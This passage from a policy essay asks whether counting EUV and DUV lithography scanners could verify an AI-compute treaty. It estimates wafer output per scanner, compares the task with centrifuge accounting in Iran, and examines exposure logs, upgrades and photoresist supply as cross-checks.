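wafers a year. For the older 5-nanometre process, which has up to 14 EUV layers according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*, the result is 128,000.

Factories get much less output from a scanner than its rated speed implies. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* gives that speed for a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and the machine runs slower when a factory uses more light to print cleaner lines. Scanners also wait for wafers, change masks and print test patterns. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a forum post about a company talk, reports that between 92 and 102 EUV machines exposed about 11 million wafers in the second quarter of 2021. That is roughly 1,250 a day for each machine, half the peak of 2,500 that Chen also gives.

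Kandek (2026) summarises newer figures from Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin-generation AI chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 memory wafers. Together these need about 2 million EUV exposures, a year's work for 3.5 scanners, or about 570,000 exposures per scanner.

| Basis | Exposures a year per scanner | 3-nanometre wafers (25 exposures) | 5-nanometre wafers (14 exposures) |
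|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed, running 93 per cent of the time | 1,790,000 | 72,000 | 128,000 |
| Best daily output, 2021 | 910,000 | 37,000 | 65,000 |
| Average machine, 2021 | 450,000 | 18,000 | 32,000 |
| Patel's estimate, 2026 | 570,000 | 23,000 | 41,000 |

The 2026 estimate is probably the best guide, although it is one analyst's figure and the machines in a given factory may do better or worse. It implies that one scanner can print enough chips in a year for nearly 0.3 gigawatts of AI computing. In the original interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at roughly 2 to 2.5 gigawatts each in early 2026. A single missed scanner could thus add about an eighth of that amount every year.

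A 1 per cent undercount of the world's EUV machines would leave out three or four, enough to make about a gigawatt of chips a year. The centrifuges left out by a 1 per cent undercount at Natanz would have taken more than a century to enrich enough natural uranium for a weapon. A scanner count therefore has to be almost exact, which is feasible for EUV because there are only about 340 machines in the world.

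A hidden scanner would probably fall well short of these figures. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an EUV machine needs constant adjustment and cannot print a leading-edge chip without special materials and equipment from a few other suppliers. Its owner would also have to hide a chip factory around it, or run it in a declared factory where inspectors might see it. But an agreement that relied on these difficulties would assume that the state couldn't solve them.

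### Why the number of machines does not fix output

In early 2025 Iran had almost 16,900 centrifuges enriching uranium, with a combined capacity of about 43,800 SWU a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). That is about 3.3 times as many machines as the deal allowed at Natanz but nearly 11 times the output, because many were newer models. Voûte and Lincy report that Iranian officials claim 40 to 50 SWU for the IR-9, a centrifuge more than five metres tall. If that is true, one IR-9 would match the output of more than 50 IR-1s.

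Claims about output are often wrong. Iran gave the IR-2m a nominal capacity of 6 SWU, but some experts estimated 3 to 4 in operation. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can settle such a disagreement by measuring the amount of uranium produced and its enrichment level. To determine the output of scanners, they would have to rely on the maker's specifications and service logs, or count wafers.

Upgrades can also make installed scanners faster. ASML says that its NXE:3800E at full specification is 37 per cent faster than the model before it, and that in 2025 it upgraded machines already in customers' factories to the same standard. Such upgrades are routine, and in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, Dassen says that more upgrades to installed EUV machines helped to raise ASML's service revenue that year. The company also told investors that its advanced customers would add about 30 per cent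 more EUV capacity in 2025 with about the same number of new machines as in 2024, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

Users also improve output. TSMC had ten times as many EUV scanners in 2023 as in 2019 but printed 30 times as many EUV wafers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. The site attributes the extra output to TSMC's own methods of getting more wafers from each machine and reducing downtime. Inspectors who counted only machines would have missed two-thirds of the growth.

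A limit can allow for speed by counting capacity as well as machines. If a state has n_i scanners of type i, and each can expose r_i wafers an hour, the total is

R = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …

Forty scanners that each process 160 wafers an hour can together process 6,400. If an upgrade raises the rate to 220, the same 40 scanners can process 8,800 wafers an hour, which would have taken 55 scanners at the old rate. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML plans a model for the 2030s that handles at least 400 wafers an hour, and 40 of those would match at least 100 of the original scanners. A list of permitted models, like the deal's restriction to the IR-1 centrifuge, would avoid the need to calculate these equivalents.

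A scanner's output depends on the number of exposures per wafer as well as its speed. ASML's managers said in January 2026 that key customers were using EUV for more layers, according to AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*. A scanner that prints more layers per wafer finishes fewer wafers, though the chips on them may be better. ASML's newest machines, with a numerical aperture of 0.55, can print in one exposure some layers that need two on a standard EUV scanner. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* reports that ten are running at four customers and that ASML wants them available 90 per cent of the time. At 175 wafers an hour, such a machine would do the work of about one and a half standard ones on those layers.

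Repeated exposure also lets a state without EUV scanners make chips that would normally need them. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, against nine with EUV. The extra steps add less machine time than the step counts suggest, because immersion scanners are fast and most of a chip's layers don't need EUV anyway. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. Failed chips are a bigger problem. They estimate that as few as 20 per cent of the chips from SMIC's 5-nanometre process work, and that the process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's. A limit on EUV scanners alone would make AI chips more expensive for such a state without capping how many it could make.

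### What the machines are printing

A scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, and operators change masks routinely. Kandek notes that TSMC and others have been making fewer phone chips and more AI chips, and that the phone maker Xiaomi is cutting production by half. If every scanner in those factories had been on a register, the entries would not have changed.

The same applies to the machines in China. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has been testing a DUV scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips to make 7-nanometre and possibly 5-nanometre ones. Only a few machines need to switch to this work. They expect China to be able to make the 1.6 million AI processor chips that Huawei wants in 2026. About 60 chips of the largest size a scanner can print fit on a wafer, so if one in five works, Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers. They write that a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography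 steps, and that factories must repeat about a dozen of these two to four times. At 116 exposures per wafer, Huawei's order would take about 15 million exposures.

By one estimate, an immersion scanner could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, assuming it never stops. Seven machines would be enough at that rate. If immersion scanners, like EUV ones, achieve about a third of their rated output, it would take about 20. Inspectors could confirm that all of China's several hundred immersion scanners were in place and still not know whether none or 20 of them were making AI chips.

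Centrifuges have a similar problem, because the same machines can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But inspectors can measure the enrichment of the gas, and the uranium particles left behind show past enrichment. Printing chips leaves no such residue, so to learn what a scanner has printed, inspectors need its records, a look at the wafers, or a check on the chips that leave the factory.

The machine's own records would allow something like material accountancy. If a factory declares W_j wafers of type j, each with n_j EUV exposures, the scanners' logs should show a total of

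E = W₁n₁ + W₂n₂ + …

If a factory declares 40,000 wafers with 25 exposures each and 100,000 with 14, its logs should show 2.4 million exposures. If they show 2.9 million, the factory might have printed 20,000 more wafers of the first type, enough for a third of a gigawatt of Rubin chips. Test wafers and reprinted layers would explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. But the owner controls the logs and could alter them unless the toolmaker sealed the recorder.

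The sum also does not distinguish between designs. A phone chip and an AI chip on the same process need about the same number of exposures, so a factory could declare one and print the other. Inspectors could often tell them apart from a blurred photograph of a finished wafer, because a phone processor measures about 100 square millimetres and an AI chip up to about 800. This would not work for AI chips that designers split into small pieces and join after printing, as some already do.

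Checks further along the production line would avoid this. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI*, part of a draft treaty on AI, would require monitoring of later stages such as chip testing and server assembly, as well as inputs such as EUV scanners. Sales of AI chips between member states would normally be approved, but the rules would be stricter for the equipment that makes them. Its reasoning is that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them after the state has left the treaty. That is a good reason to count scanners even though a count doesn't show how they are used, because inspectors could still learn how much a state might produce if it withdrew.

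### How well scanners suit a count

Scanners suit item accountancy better than centrifuges, but verification would depend more on the count. A scanner is too large to hide in an ordinary workshop. Gilli and colleagues write that vibrations from passing traffic can push an EUV machine out of tolerance, so the building has to isolate it. Separate modules would be easier to hide.

There are few lithography tools, and they last a long time. ASML says that about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Inspectors would therefore have few retired machines to record, whereas IR-1 centrifuges broke every month, and each breakage gave Iran a chance to misreport a loss.

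Makers' delivery lists give inspectors a second record, which they never had for Iran's rotors. They have no such record for scanners that China builds itself. Gilli and colleagues think those scanners are still in development, but if their number grew quickly, the register would be least reliable for the most important machines.

A scanner's need for servicing limits what its owner can gain by hiding it. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' factories, and each trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone, according to Gilli and colleagues. Fedasiuk and Torres say the DUV machines in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML. The owner of a stolen EUV scanner in China would lose this support at once and, unlike the owners of immersion scanners there, would have no other machines to strip for parts.

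Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspecting scanners than it might seem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nuclear inspections already apply to many private energy companies. Ownership of EUV scanners is also concentrated. TSMC alone had 56 per cent of the world's total in 2023, according to AnandTech. Immersion scanners are spread among more companies and countries, so inspectors would need many more access agreements.

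A more serious objection is that scanners have ordinary commercial uses. Every scanner in a chip factory has a lawful reason to be there, and a limit on numbers would also restrict chips for cars and phones. The deal limited Iran's enrichment plants even though they too had a declared civilian purpose. But Iran hardly needed to make its own fuel, because Russia supplied the fuel for its only nuclear power station, while the world's economy depends on chips. A state could accept a count without a limit much more easily than a limit like Iran's.

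Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to checking use than to counting. The exposure logs needed to check use would also show how much each customer orders, how often the factory has to print a layer again, and how fast it is improving. Chip makers might therefore agree to a count and refuse everything else. That would give a reliable figure for the number of scanners but only a rough one for what they could make.

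The lack of a second count is the hardest objection to answer. Silicon wafers could not be counted for this purpose as uranium was, because factories use tens of millions a year and one scanner's share would be too small to detect in the total. The special supplies for EUV are more promising. Gilli and colleagues report that a small group of Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for the wafers, and that two or three companies worldwide make the blank masks. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes practically all the machines that apply and develop EUV photoresist.

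A factory usually places one such coating machine next to each scanner, so Tokyo Electron's deliveries should roughly match ASML's. Inspectors could compare the two lists and ask for an explanation when a coating machine is at an address with no declared scanner. In the 2026 dispute, this would have been evidence from a company other than ASML. Photoresist could give a rough check on use. If each exposure takes 2 millilitres, a scanner at Patel's rate uses about 1,100 litres a year. The resist keeps for months rather than decades, so a state could not stockpile it as it could uranium, but a delivery van could carry a year's supply. The check would be much weaker for immersion scanners, because factories worldwide buy the same kinds of resist for ordinary chips.
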